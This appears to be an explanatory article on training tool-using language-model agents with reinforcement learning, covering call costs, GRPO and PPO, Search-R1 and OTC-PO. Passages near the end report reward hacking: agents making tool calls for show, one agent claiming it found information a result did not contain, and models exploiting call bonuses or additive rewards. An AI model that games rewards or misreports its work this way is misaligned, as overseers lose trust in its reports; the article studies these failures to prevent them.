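# Reinforcement learning for tool-using language-model agents: when to call a tool and what a call is worth

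## How a tool-using agent works and how it is trained

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reasons in text, acts, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. Most of its actions are tool calls, requests to something outside the model, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or another language model. Tools supply facts missing from the model's training data and exact calculations that the model does badly on its own. Tool calls also cost money and take time, and sometimes they return something misleading. Developers therefore want an agent that calls a tool when it will help and otherwise answers directly. One way to train such an agent is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the score for each attempt is used to adjust its later behavior.

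### One question, answered three ways

A model might be asked, "How old was the architect of the Sydney Opera House when the building opened?" It first writes what it can recall, which is that the architect was Jørn Utzon and the building opened in October 1973, and notes that it is uncertain of Utzon's birth date. It then writes a search query between two markers that the developer has reserved for queries. When the model writes the closing marker, the program running it pauses it, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the text. The model then resumes, finds the date 9 April 1918 in the results, subtracts, and writes "55" between a pair of answer markers, which ends the attempt. The full record, from the question to the "55", is called a trajectory.

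*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this loop with two further rules. The program stops the attempt after a maximum number of actions, and if the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. *ReAct* (2022) had introduced the basic loop earlier, using prompts alone. It separated actions, which change something outside the model and bring back a result, from thoughts, which do neither.

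In a fixed pipeline, by contrast, a developer sets the steps in advance: send the user's question to the search engine, give the model the top results, and have the model answer. Every question gets exactly one search, even "What is two plus two?", which needs none. The opera-house question also gets one search, in the user's wording, and if the top pages give the opening date but no birth date, the model cannot search again.

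A prompted agent runs the full loop and chooses its own calls under written instructions, such as "search only if you are unsure", but has not been trained for this purpose. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. A trained agent runs the same loop as a prompted one. Training changes only how likely the model is to search, write a particular query, or stop.

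How good are the choices of an agent without such training? Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models the same 500 requests to describe entities mentioned in real chat logs, first with no search, then with a compulsory search, then with the choice left to the model. Another language model graded the factual accuracy of each answer from 0 to 1. Four of the seven show the range:

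| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses (share searched) | Better option in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was effectively choosing when to search. GPT-5.5 searched on a third of the requests and scored no better than it did without searching. For GPT-OSS and Mistral, always searching scored better than letting the model decide. The last column somewhat overstates the ideal because it takes the better of two scores after seeing both, so part of its lead must be luck that no rule could predict. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompting gave only limited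 control over the decision to call a tool, and that on hard tasks accuracy fell considerably for each call avoided.

### What a call costs and when it pays

The easiest cost of a tool call to see is its fee. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both listed web search at $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. Running code on OpenAI's servers started at three cents for a 20-minute session.

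Companies also charge for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. At the 4 dollars per million input tokens that it charged for Claude Opus 5.5, reading one page costs another cent, as much as the search that found it. The page then stays in the text, so the company bills for it again at every later step, though at a steep discount if the system has kept a stored copy. The user also has to wait while the search runs and the model reads.

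Finally, a search can make a good answer worse, so some searches would be worth avoiding even if they were free and instant. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers by how accurate they were without search. After a search, 44% of the 350 poor or middling answers improved, but 32% of the 150 good ones got worse.

The rule that follows is simple to state: a call is worth making when the expected gain in task value exceeds the cost of the call. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on agents that read images, traces the idea to Howard's work of 1966 on the value of information. If a right answer is worth $V$, the agent's chance of being right is $p_0$ without the call and $p_1$ with it, and the call costs $c$, then the agent should call when

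$$V\,(p_1 - p_0) > c.$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 20 cents and a search costs 3 cents, one each for the fee, the tokens and the wait. If searching raises the chance of success from 60% to 85%, the gain is worth 5 cents and the agent should search. If it raises the chance from 95% to 97%, the gain is worth only 0.4 cents and the agent should answer directly. If searching lowers the chance, the agent should not search even for free. The break-even point is a rise of 15 percentage points (3 divided by 20), so when the agent already has more than an 85% chance of being right, no search is worth its cost, however good the search engine. Wu and colleagues make the general point that the gain from a tool can never exceed the gap between the model's performance without it and perfect performance. Much of the decision therefore depends on how well the agent can judge its chance of being right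 without the tool.

In practice, the agent doesn't know $p_0$ or $p_1$, and a single attempt doesn't reveal them. As *ToolGate* notes, an attempt shows what happened with the call or what happened without it, but never both.

### Calls that pay only together

The rule needs care when one call depends on the result of another. Suppose a user asks for the population of the town where a little-known novelist grew up. The agent has a 5% chance of guessing right. A first search can find the town's name, but the name alone leaves the chance at 5%. A search for the population is useless without the name. Together, the two searches raise the chance to 85%.

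The first search gains nothing by itself and costs 3 cents, so an agent that considers only the immediate effect will skip it and never reach the second. The two searches together gain 16 cents (80 percentage points of 20 cents) and cost 6, for a profit of 10 cents. The gain from the first call therefore has to include what the agent can do afterwards, even when the first search might fail. Suppose it finds the town only half the time, and the agent gives up when it fails. The agent spends 3 cents on the first search and has a 50% chance of gaining another 13 cents (the 16-cent gain less 3 cents for the second search), for an average profit of 3.5 cents. The plan loses money on average if the first search succeeds less than about 23% of the time.

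So the thing to score is the whole trajectory.

### The formal model

Researchers model a tool-using agent's task as a partially observable decision process. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) define this process with six elements: states, observations, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Four of these elements and the trajectory they produce are enough for what follows.

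- The state is everything that bears on the task at a given moment, including the contents of the web or of a company's database. Most of it stays hidden from the agent.
- An observation is the part that reaches the agent, such as the text of a search result.
- An action is either ordinary text, which leaves the outside world as it was, or a tool call, which fetches information or changes something.
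- The trajectory is the sequence of actions and results up to the final answer.
- The reward is a number for how well the agent did. It may come only at the end or partly along the way.

The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in view of everything in the text so far. Training adjusts the model's internal weights, written $\theta$, to raise the average reward. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put cost into that aim explicitly:

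$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}(\tau)\,\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight cost gets relative to success. The formula does not specify the cost, which can be the number of calls, the delay, the fees, or even the risk of harm.

If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the 20-cent answer and 3-cent search from above give a $\lambda$ of 0.15 per search. Two searches for the novelist's town then score 0.85 minus 0.30, or 0.55 on average, against 0.05 for a guess. At $\lambda = 0$, extra searches don't lower the agent's score. Above 0.40, the guess scores better, and an agent that maximises this objective will correctly learn to stop searching. The developer's choice of $\lambda$ sets how much a right answer counts relative to a search, and a careless choice can produce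 an agent that never searches.

### Learning from scored attempts

The obvious way to train a neural network is to measure the error at the output and trace it back, by calculus, through every step that produced it. A search engine breaks that chain, because nobody can differentiate through it. Policy-gradient methods get round the problem. They need only the probabilities that the model itself gave to the text it wrote, and they treat the tool as a black box. The basic update, which goes by the name REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

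$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

The first factor is the reward minus a baseline $b$, and the second is the change in the weights that would make the model's own choices in this trajectory more likely. The update therefore makes those choices more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates vary less with the luck of each attempt.

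A good baseline is the score one would normally expect on this task. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict that score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same task instead, so it doesn't need the second network. One round goes as follows.

1. The current model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at one task. The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which produced a well-known reasoning model, used 16 per question.
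2. A checker gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage.
5. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. A cap removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

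Here are four rollouts of one question, scored first on correctness alone and then with the price of 0.15 per search:

| Rollout | Answer | Searches | Reward, correctness only | Advantage | Reward with price | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.85 | +1.28 |
| B | right | 3 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.55 | +0.61 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.61 |
| D | wrong | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.28 |

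In the column with the search penalty, the average reward is 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.451, so rollout A gets (0.85 − 0.275) / 0.451 = 1.28. If only correctness is rewarded, the update reinforces A and B equally, although B made three times as many searches. Adding the penalty makes the update favour A.

Dividing by the standard deviation in the third step has an important side effect when the reward includes a penalty $\lambda$ for each search. Suppose all four rollouts are right, three without searching and one with a single search. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.85, and the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.001 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. So whenever a group is all right or all wrong, a tiny penalty discourages searching as strongly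 as a large one. If every rollout fails, the one with the fewest searches gets a positive advantage, even if the task needed more searching.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified the broader fault that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. In the all-right group above, it would give +0.04 and −0.11, and a smaller tool-call penalty would shrink both. GRPO also divides by the length of each response, which softens the penalty on long wrong answers, and Dr. GRPO drops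 this division too.

Group comparison has two limits, whatever the reward. First, rollout B's two surplus searches get the same positive advantage as its useful one, and only many further comparisons can distinguish the useful search from the surplus ones. Second, if all the rollouts in a group search, the group contains no evidence about what would have happened without searching. Very long tasks also make group comparison harder in practice. Wolfe reports in *Agentic RL*, an overview of training methods, that the developers of the model GLM-5.2 went back to PPO because their system splits long trajectories into pieces, so rollouts of the same task yield different numbers of pieces with very different lengths.

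Tool-using agents need one more change to the algorithm. A trajectory mixes text the model wrote with text a tool returned, and the update must skip the tool's text. Consider a rollout with 300 tokens of reasoning and queries and one web page of 2,500 tokens. Without a correction, nearly nine tenths of the update would go into changing how likely the model is to produce the words of the web page, rather than improving its queries and its use of the results. Jin and colleagues therefore multiply each token's contribution to the update by 1 if the model generated it and by 0 if the search engine returned it. They apply the same mask to the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. The page remains in the context, so it still affects what the model writes next.

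### Why imitation does not teach the price of a call

Many developers start with a cheaper way to train an agent. They collect trajectories from people or from a stronger model and train the agent to reproduce them token by token. This works well for teaching the form of a tool call, such as the markers and the order of the arguments, but it is a poor way to teach the agent when a call is worth making.

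One problem with imitation is that the recording reflects what the stronger model needed to look up, which may differ from what the agent needs. If the stronger model looked up Utzon's date of birth, the agent learns to look up such dates, even if it could have recalled this one. It also learns to state dates confidently where the stronger model knew them, including dates it will get wrong. The recording shows only one course of action, so it gives no evidence of whether the same answer would have come out without the search. The training target is the recorded text, with no term for fees or delay, so doubling the price of a search would not change it. A developer can account for fees and delay by generating many attempts and keeping only the successful ones where both were low, but then a score selects the training data and the method is most of the way to reinforcement learning. In *Agentic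 Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) accordingly place the choice between calling a tool and relying on the model's own knowledge among the problems for reward-driven training, though they expect practical systems to combine such training with imitation and prompting.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent try both calling a tool and answering without one, so the results reflect its own abilities and mistakes. The reward can also include a penalty for tool calls, but the designer has to add it. Wolfe describes ToRL, a project that trained mathematics agents to write and run code, with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for running the code. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of problems on which the agent used code rose from 40% to 80%.

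## Search-R1, a search agent rewarded only for correct answers

ToRL's mathematics agents ran code more and more often under a reward that had no penalty for running it. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2025, applies the same kind of reward to search. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for searching. Search-R1 later served as a baseline for methods that do penalize calls, such as OTC-PO, which rewards correct answers with few calls.

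### Design and results

The agent works in the same loop as in the opera-house example, writing its queries and final answer between reserved markers. Jin and colleagues tell it to search if it lacks some knowledge, and that it can do so any number of times. But the program stops every attempt after four actions, so the agent can search at most three times and still answer. Each search returns the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

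The training questions come from two public collections. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one article. Each question has a reference answer, but no label for whether it needs a search. The program compares the text between the answer markers with the reference, and only an exact match earns the reward. Jin and colleagues gave no credit for a good query or a well-formed attempt. They also set the discount factor to 1, so a right answer after three searches earns the same reward as an immediate one.

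Search-R1 starts from Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and trains them mainly with PPO for 500 updates. Each model comes in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over seven question sets, five of which were not used in training.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
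|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Fixed pipeline, one search | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Prompted search agent (Search-o1) | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base model | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1, base model | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Search-R1, instruct model | 32.5 | 38.5 | 43.3 |

With 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 scored about 40% higher than the fixed pipeline in relative terms. That comparison overstates the benefit of the search training, because the model in the fixed pipeline had no training on such questions. Training probably teaches the expected wording of answers, and an exact-match test marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. Even without a search engine, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter instruct model's score on Natural Questions from 13.4% to 27.0%. In a fairer comparison,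 between two base models that both had reinforcement learning, the one with search still scored 15.5 points higher than the one without.

Masking the retrieved text out of the update raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's score from 34.3% to 43.1%. The choice between PPO and GRPO is less clear. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many updates. It scored lower than PPO when training started from the base model (35.0% against 43.1%) and slightly higher when it started from the instruct model (39.6% against 38.5%).

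### How a habit of searching emerges

Because the instructions mention searching, some of the untrained model's attempts contain a query and some don't, and training uses that variation. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the question is where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model they had trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and eventually answered "McComb, Mississippi".

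Suppose an early version of the agent makes five attempts at this question. It answers correctly in the two attempts where it searches and incorrectly in the three where it guesses. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives each searching attempt an advantage of +1.22 and each guess −0.82. The update raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in the searching attempts, including the marker that opens a query.

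A short calculation gives the general rule. Let $s$ be the probability that the agent searches on a given question, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be its chances of being right with and without the search. Its expected reward is $s\,p_1 + (1-s)\,p_0$. Inside the model, the preference for searching is a number $z$ that can take any value and fixes the probability through $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward then changes with $z$ at the rate

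$$s(1-s)\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

The last factor is the same gain that appeared in the rule for when a call is worth making, but here the threshold is zero because the reward doesn't penalize searching. Training pushes the agent to search more where searching helps and less where it hurts. Where searching makes no difference, the average push is zero. The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest when the agent searches half the time. It is zero when the agent always or never searches, because then there are no attempts of the other kind to compare with.

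The agent uses the same weights for every question, so an update from a question about an obscure perfume also changes how it handles similar-looking questions that it could answer from memory. Separate successes can therefore become a general habit of searching. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, responses got shorter over the first 100 updates as the model dropped filler words, and the reward rose only slightly. After that, the agent searched increasingly often and the reward rose substantially.

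### Does a reward without a price cause overuse?

There is a simple argument that an agent trained this way will search too much. The reward doesn't penalize searches, and extra evidence seldom hurts, so it is rational for the agent to search again whenever that has any chance of helping, however small the gain and however many resources the search uses.

The perfume example fits the prediction. After its second search, the agent had the whole answer, "McComb, Mississippi", and then ran a third search for McComb's location. Jin and colleagues describe this as self-verification, but the question needed no more evidence. CARE-PO's developers later looked for removable calls like this one in attempts at GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Their method penalizes each call by an amount that depends on the task's difficulty.

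The premise that calls carry no penalty is nearly true of Search-R1, except that the agent is limited to four actions. An agent that uses all four to search never answers and scores 0, so searching with the last action can forfeit a reward it would have earned by answering. Earlier searches reduce the reward only if the agent later runs out of actions.

The premise that extra evidence seldom hurts is much weaker. Jin and colleagues trained versions of the agent that received one, three or five passages per search, and these scored 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0% respectively. The five-passage version learned fastest at first, but its reward then declined. They suggest that the additional passages were often irrelevant, which misled the agent and may have taught it to ignore search results. The experiment did not vary the number of searches, but an unnecessary search also adds passages to the text.

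Even a calculator, which returns nothing irrelevant, can lower a model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues gave one to Llama 3.2 3B for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. The model called it on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When they allowed calls on only a fifth of the problems, it got 14% right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difficulty in a stronger model. Before any training as a tool-using agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 63.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition by reasoning alone, but only 17.9% when working as one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also dispute the common assumption that tools reliably improve reasoning in *Are Tools All We Need?*

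A correctness reward already discourages calls that lower the chance of a right answer, so the argument from free calls holds only in a narrower form. The reward gives the agent no reason to avoid a call that helps but isn't worth its price, such as a one-cent search that raises the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. If a call doesn't change that chance, the reward gives no reason to make it or avoid it, and whether the agent makes it depends on its earlier habits and on luck.

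### Call counts fell in some projects and rose in others

On that reading, call counts could rise or fall during training, and both happen. The clearest example of a fall is in *OpenThinkIMG*, where Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small image-reading model to answer questions about charts using tools that could mark a point, draw a reference line, zoom in or read text. The model first imitated 1,471 tool-using trajectories, mixed with as many examples of reasoning in text alone. They then trained it for 500 GRPO updates, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, these rewards produce the same advantages as Search-R1's 1 and 0.

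The average number of calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12, while accuracy on test questions rose from 45.7% after imitation to 59.4%. Su and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to call tools only when they were useful, but the average would fall in the same way if the agent were giving up on tools. A version they trained without the tools' visual output reached 51.6%, which is 7.8 points lower. At 0.12 calls per question, the agent can use a tool on no more than 12% of questions. If it called at the same rate in the test, about two thirds of its calls would have to turn a wrong answer into a right one to explain the whole gap, so some of the gap probably has another source.

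Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, saw the opposite trend on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 can make 44 as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). Their agent had a calculator and was rewarded only for its final answer. They first used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Calculator calls rose from fewer than one per attempt to about one. The share of puzzles solved on the first try rose from 35.8% to 56.6% after 100 updates, compared with 50.6% for a version without the calculator.

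The calculator evidently helped, but not every call was necessary. In the example above, the agent worked out by hand that 88 / 2 = 44, then "double-checked" the whole expression with the calculator. It learned this pattern from its imitation data, where Xu and Wang had added a confirming call to solutions that were already correct. When GRPO replaced RLOO, the same agent's reward and tool use both collapsed after roughly 30 updates, which Xu and Wang attribute to unstable division by the group's standard deviation. A fall in calls can therefore also result from a failure of the training algorithm.

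Yu and colleagues compared agents that could run code, using a reward that included a bonus of 0.1 for each call, up to a cap. Despite the bonus, the strongest agents made fewer calls. They reasoned at length before calling, and more than 70% of their calls ran successfully. Weaker agents reasoned briefly, called often and failed more. The agents differed in starting model and training recipe, and the better recipes also penalised overlong outputs, so the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the better results. It is still evidence against the idea that making more calls is always rational.

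Yu and colleagues also tried a model that had already been trained heavily to reason at length without tools. It rarely ran code at the start, and its calls then fell to zero despite the bonus. The factor $s(1-s)$ may explain this, since an agent that rarely makes a call rarely receives the bonus. When they first trained the same model to imitate tool-using trajectories, it kept making calls during the later training.

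### Over-calling before reinforcement learning

If earlier habits matter this much, some overuse may predate the reward blamed for it. Wu and colleagues gave their seven models no Search-R1-style training, and the models' search rates already ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.5 searched on some requests that it said, when asked separately, it needed no help with. Several models used the calculator on nearly every multiplication problem, including ones they could solve without it. However, these were finished products, and their makers had already trained most of them to call tools. The results show that the habits can exist before a project like Search-R1 begins, but not where they came from.

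Another paper called *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin inside the model. It tested six small models on When2Call, a benchmark in which some requests need a tool call and others need a different response, such as a question to the user. The models were right on 92% to 99% of the requests that needed a call but on only 2% to 42% of the rest. In one example, a user asked for music on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model called the tool anyway.

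Shi and colleagues studied the decision using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. One set of features was more active before a tool call, and another was more active before a question to the user. If only the balance between the two sets mattered, a model would call a tool half the time when they were equally active. Qwen3.5-4B did so 89% of the time, and the other five models tested were also biased toward calling. Shifting the internal activity to cancel this bias improved accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, which is evidence that the bias helps cause unnecessary calls.

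They also found the lean in a version of Qwen3.5-4B from before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and apply most reinforcement learning. In that model, at least, a correctness reward for agents can't have created it. The comparison doesn't identify which part of the earlier training did. Acting on an incomplete request is also a different fault from searching when the model could answer correctly without it, and not every model over-calls, since Mistral 3.1 never searched in Wu and colleagues' test. An agent starts reinforcement learning with a habit of calling tools too often or too rarely, and a reward for correctness alone corrects that habit only where it changes the answers.

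### Calls for show and credit for single calls

Some calls contribute nothing because the agent doesn't use the result. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this failure tool-call hacking and reports it in deep research agents, which search many sources to answer difficult questions. The trajectory looks like research, with queries and results in a sensible order, but the answer isn't based on the results. The paper traces the problem to rewards based mainly on the outcome, which give little information about whether the agent used its evidence. In an extreme case, the agent DeepResearcher received a tool result that apparently held nothing relevant, wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check.

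A correctness reward neither favours nor discourages such displays, but a reward for calling tools can favour them directly. Under a bonus of 0.1 per call, an agent that knows the answer could earn 1.3 instead of 1 by adding three unnecessary calls. Yu and colleagues capped their bonus to prevent such abuse. *Proof-of-Use* addresses the problem by training the agent so that its reasoning and answer depend on what it retrieved. After each result, the agent states whether the result was helpful and which source it is relying on. When given the same result as DeepResearcher, this agent marked it unhelpful, cited nothing and tried another tool.

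Unnecessary calls persist partly because a single reward covers the whole trajectory, so Search-R1's needless third search in the perfume example gets the same credit as the first two. Comparing many attempts at the same question would correct this, but training samples only a few. If most of the successful ones happen to include the extra search, the update makes that search more likely, and it then appears in even more of the successful attempts. Likewise, if the agent finds McComb with two good searches and then writes "Jackson, Mississippi", the update discourages the good searches along with the wrong answer.

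Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this second problem as a reason for scoring calls one by one. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, they train a separate model to evaluate each tool call, so that a correct call can earn a reward even when the attempt ends with a wrong answer. In the "Jackson" attempt, such a model could reward the two searches while the outcome reward penalised the answer.

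The result then depends on what the score measures. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) includes a simple score for whether a call works: about 0.33 for the right tool name with the wrong parameters, and about 0.66 for a call with the right structure that fails when run. The unnecessary search for McComb would get full marks on this scale, because it was a valid query that ran without error. *Synthesize and Reward* therefore adds separate rewards for conciseness and for completing the required steps, so the developer must know those steps in advance. *StepTool* (2024) scores each call on whether it succeeds and how much it contributes to the task, using fixed rules and ratings from GPT-4.

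A good judge of contribution would identify the third search as unnecessary, since the transcript shows that the agent already had the answer. The second search is harder to assess. It contributed Britney Spears's birthplace, but the agent might have remembered that without searching. The transcript doesn't show whether it would have, so testing this requires having the agent attempt the question without the search.

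## OTC-PO, a reward for correct answers with few calls

Several attempts at the same question give some evidence of whether a search was necessary, which a single attempt can't show. If one attempt reaches the right answer with one search and another takes three, the second probably made two too many. OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization) bases its reward on this comparison. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that each model has a minimal number of calls for each question, the fewest it needs to answer correctly. For the opera-house question, that number is zero if the model remembers Utzon's date of birth and one if it doesn't.

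Nobody knows this minimum in advance, so the method estimates it as the fewest calls in any of the model's correct rollouts. In their GRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues used the lowest count seen for each question so far in training, because this worked better than using only the current group of rollouts.

The estimate can be too low or too high. One lucky guess sets the minimum to zero, even if the model's next 50 guesses would be wrong. If the model could answer correctly without searching but searches in every rollout, the minimum stays at one or more, and the reward gives no sign that the search was unnecessary. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related criticism that the minimum drifts as the model changes, since it comes from the model's own samples.

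### The reward, worked through

Let $n$ be the estimated minimum and $m$ the number of calls in a correct rollout. When $n$ is at least 1, the efficiency score in OTC-GRPO, the GRPO version, simplifies to

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right).$$

When $n$ is 0, the score is $\cos\big(\pi m/(2m+c)\big)$, where $c$ is the limit on calls, set to 4 in the search experiments. These are the scores for correct rollouts:

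| Estimated minimum | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | – | – | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

A wrong answer scores 0 no matter how many calls the model makes. If a question needs at least one call, the score for a correct answer depends only on the ratio of calls made to the minimum needed, so making twice the minimum always gives 0.87. One extra call therefore lowers the score by 0.13 on a question that needs one call, but by only 0.01 on a question that needs five.

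Suppose a group has three correct rollouts, with one, two and three calls, and one wrong rollout. The rewards are 1, 0.87, 0.71 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +0.93, +0.58, +0.17 and −1.67. All three correct rollouts become more likely, especially the one with a single call. Without the wrong rollout, the other three advantages become +1.19, +0.07 and −1.26, so the update discourages the three-call rollout even though its answer is correct. Once the agent reliably answers a question correctly, the advantages depend only on the call count.

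OTC-PPO, the version for PPO, has no group from which to estimate the minimum number of calls. It scores every answer as if that minimum were zero, so a correct answer with no calls always earns the most.

### Why correctness multiplies the efficiency score

Wang and colleagues multiply the efficiency score by a correctness score of 1 or 0. If every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards are 0 and the update does not favor any of them, whereas a fixed penalty per search would favor the failed rollouts with fewer searches.

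They also tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. Training became unstable, and the model earned higher rewards by calling less without getting the answer right. For example, suppose that on a hard question two searches give a 25% chance of success and guessing gives none. Under OTC-PPO's scale, adding gives the searches an average reward of 0.25 + 0.71 = 0.96 and the guess 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours the guess. Multiplying favours the searches, which get an average of 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.18, while the guess gets 0.

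An added bonus can also have the opposite effect and make a model call tools too often. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model learned to judge long answers with the help of tools, and earned a bonus for choosing the right tools only when its judgment was correct. When the developers gave the bonus regardless of correctness, the model searched too much. When the bonus required a correct judgment, doubling it made little difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a run with added rewards in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. It also recommends giving such bonuses only for correct answers, and warns that only accuracy on held-out questions reveals the problem.

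Whether scores are added or multiplied doesn't always matter. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares the two methods when a model earns one score for passing tests and another for resembling human work. They performed alike on bug fixing. On a programming task with an easy way to cheat, adding still rewarded cheating, while multiplying reduced the reward to zero once the second score detected it. Multiplication seems to matter most when one score is easy to earn alone, and a model can easily earn a score for few calls by making none.

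Wang and colleagues also argue that multiplying preserves accuracy, using a proof from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025). The proof assumes that the model can learn a correct response to every training question. Such a model can reach 100% accuracy and then choose the shortest of its correct responses, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy for brevity.

A real agent can face that trade-off. Suppose it has a 60% chance of guessing right and one search raises the chance to 65%. With a minimum of zero calls, guessing earns an average reward of 0.60 and searching earns 0.65 × 0.87, or about 0.56, so training favours guessing, which is five percentage points less accurate. The proof doesn't rule out this loss of accuracy, though it may be a reasonable exchange for one fewer search.

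In general, a first search raises the expected reward under OTC-PO if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.15. The rule based on the value of a call uses the difference between the two chances instead of their ratio. If a search raises the chance from 2% to 4%, it raises the expected OTC-PO reward, but on a 20-cent answer the gain is worth 0.4 cents and the search costs 3. OTC-PO also doesn't penalize calls in failed attempts, although a search company charges for them.

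### Results against Search-R1

Wang and colleagues trained OTC-PO and their own copies of Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, then the average number of searches per question, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Questions in the last four sets need facts from more than one source.

| Question set | Search-R1, PPO | Search-R1, GRPO | OTC-PPO | OTC-GRPO |
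|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.9 / 3.28 | 39.9 / 1.70 | 44.6 / 1.04 | 44.4 / 0.99 |
| TriviaQA | 59.6 / 3.35 | 57.8 / 1.70 | 62.3 / 1.07 | 59.7 / 0.43 |
| PopQA | 42.0 / 3.32 | 41.1 / 1.75 | 42.5 / 1.08 | 43.1 / 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 38.0 / 3.74 | 34.1 / 2.11 | 38.3 / 1.46 | 36.6 / 1.01 |
| 2Wiki | 32.6 / 4.12 | 34.0 / 2.52 | 36.3 / 1.87 | 31.1 / 0.94 |
| Musique | 13.5 / 4.29 | 13.0 / 2.62 | 15.2 / 1.94 | 13.0 / 1.22 |
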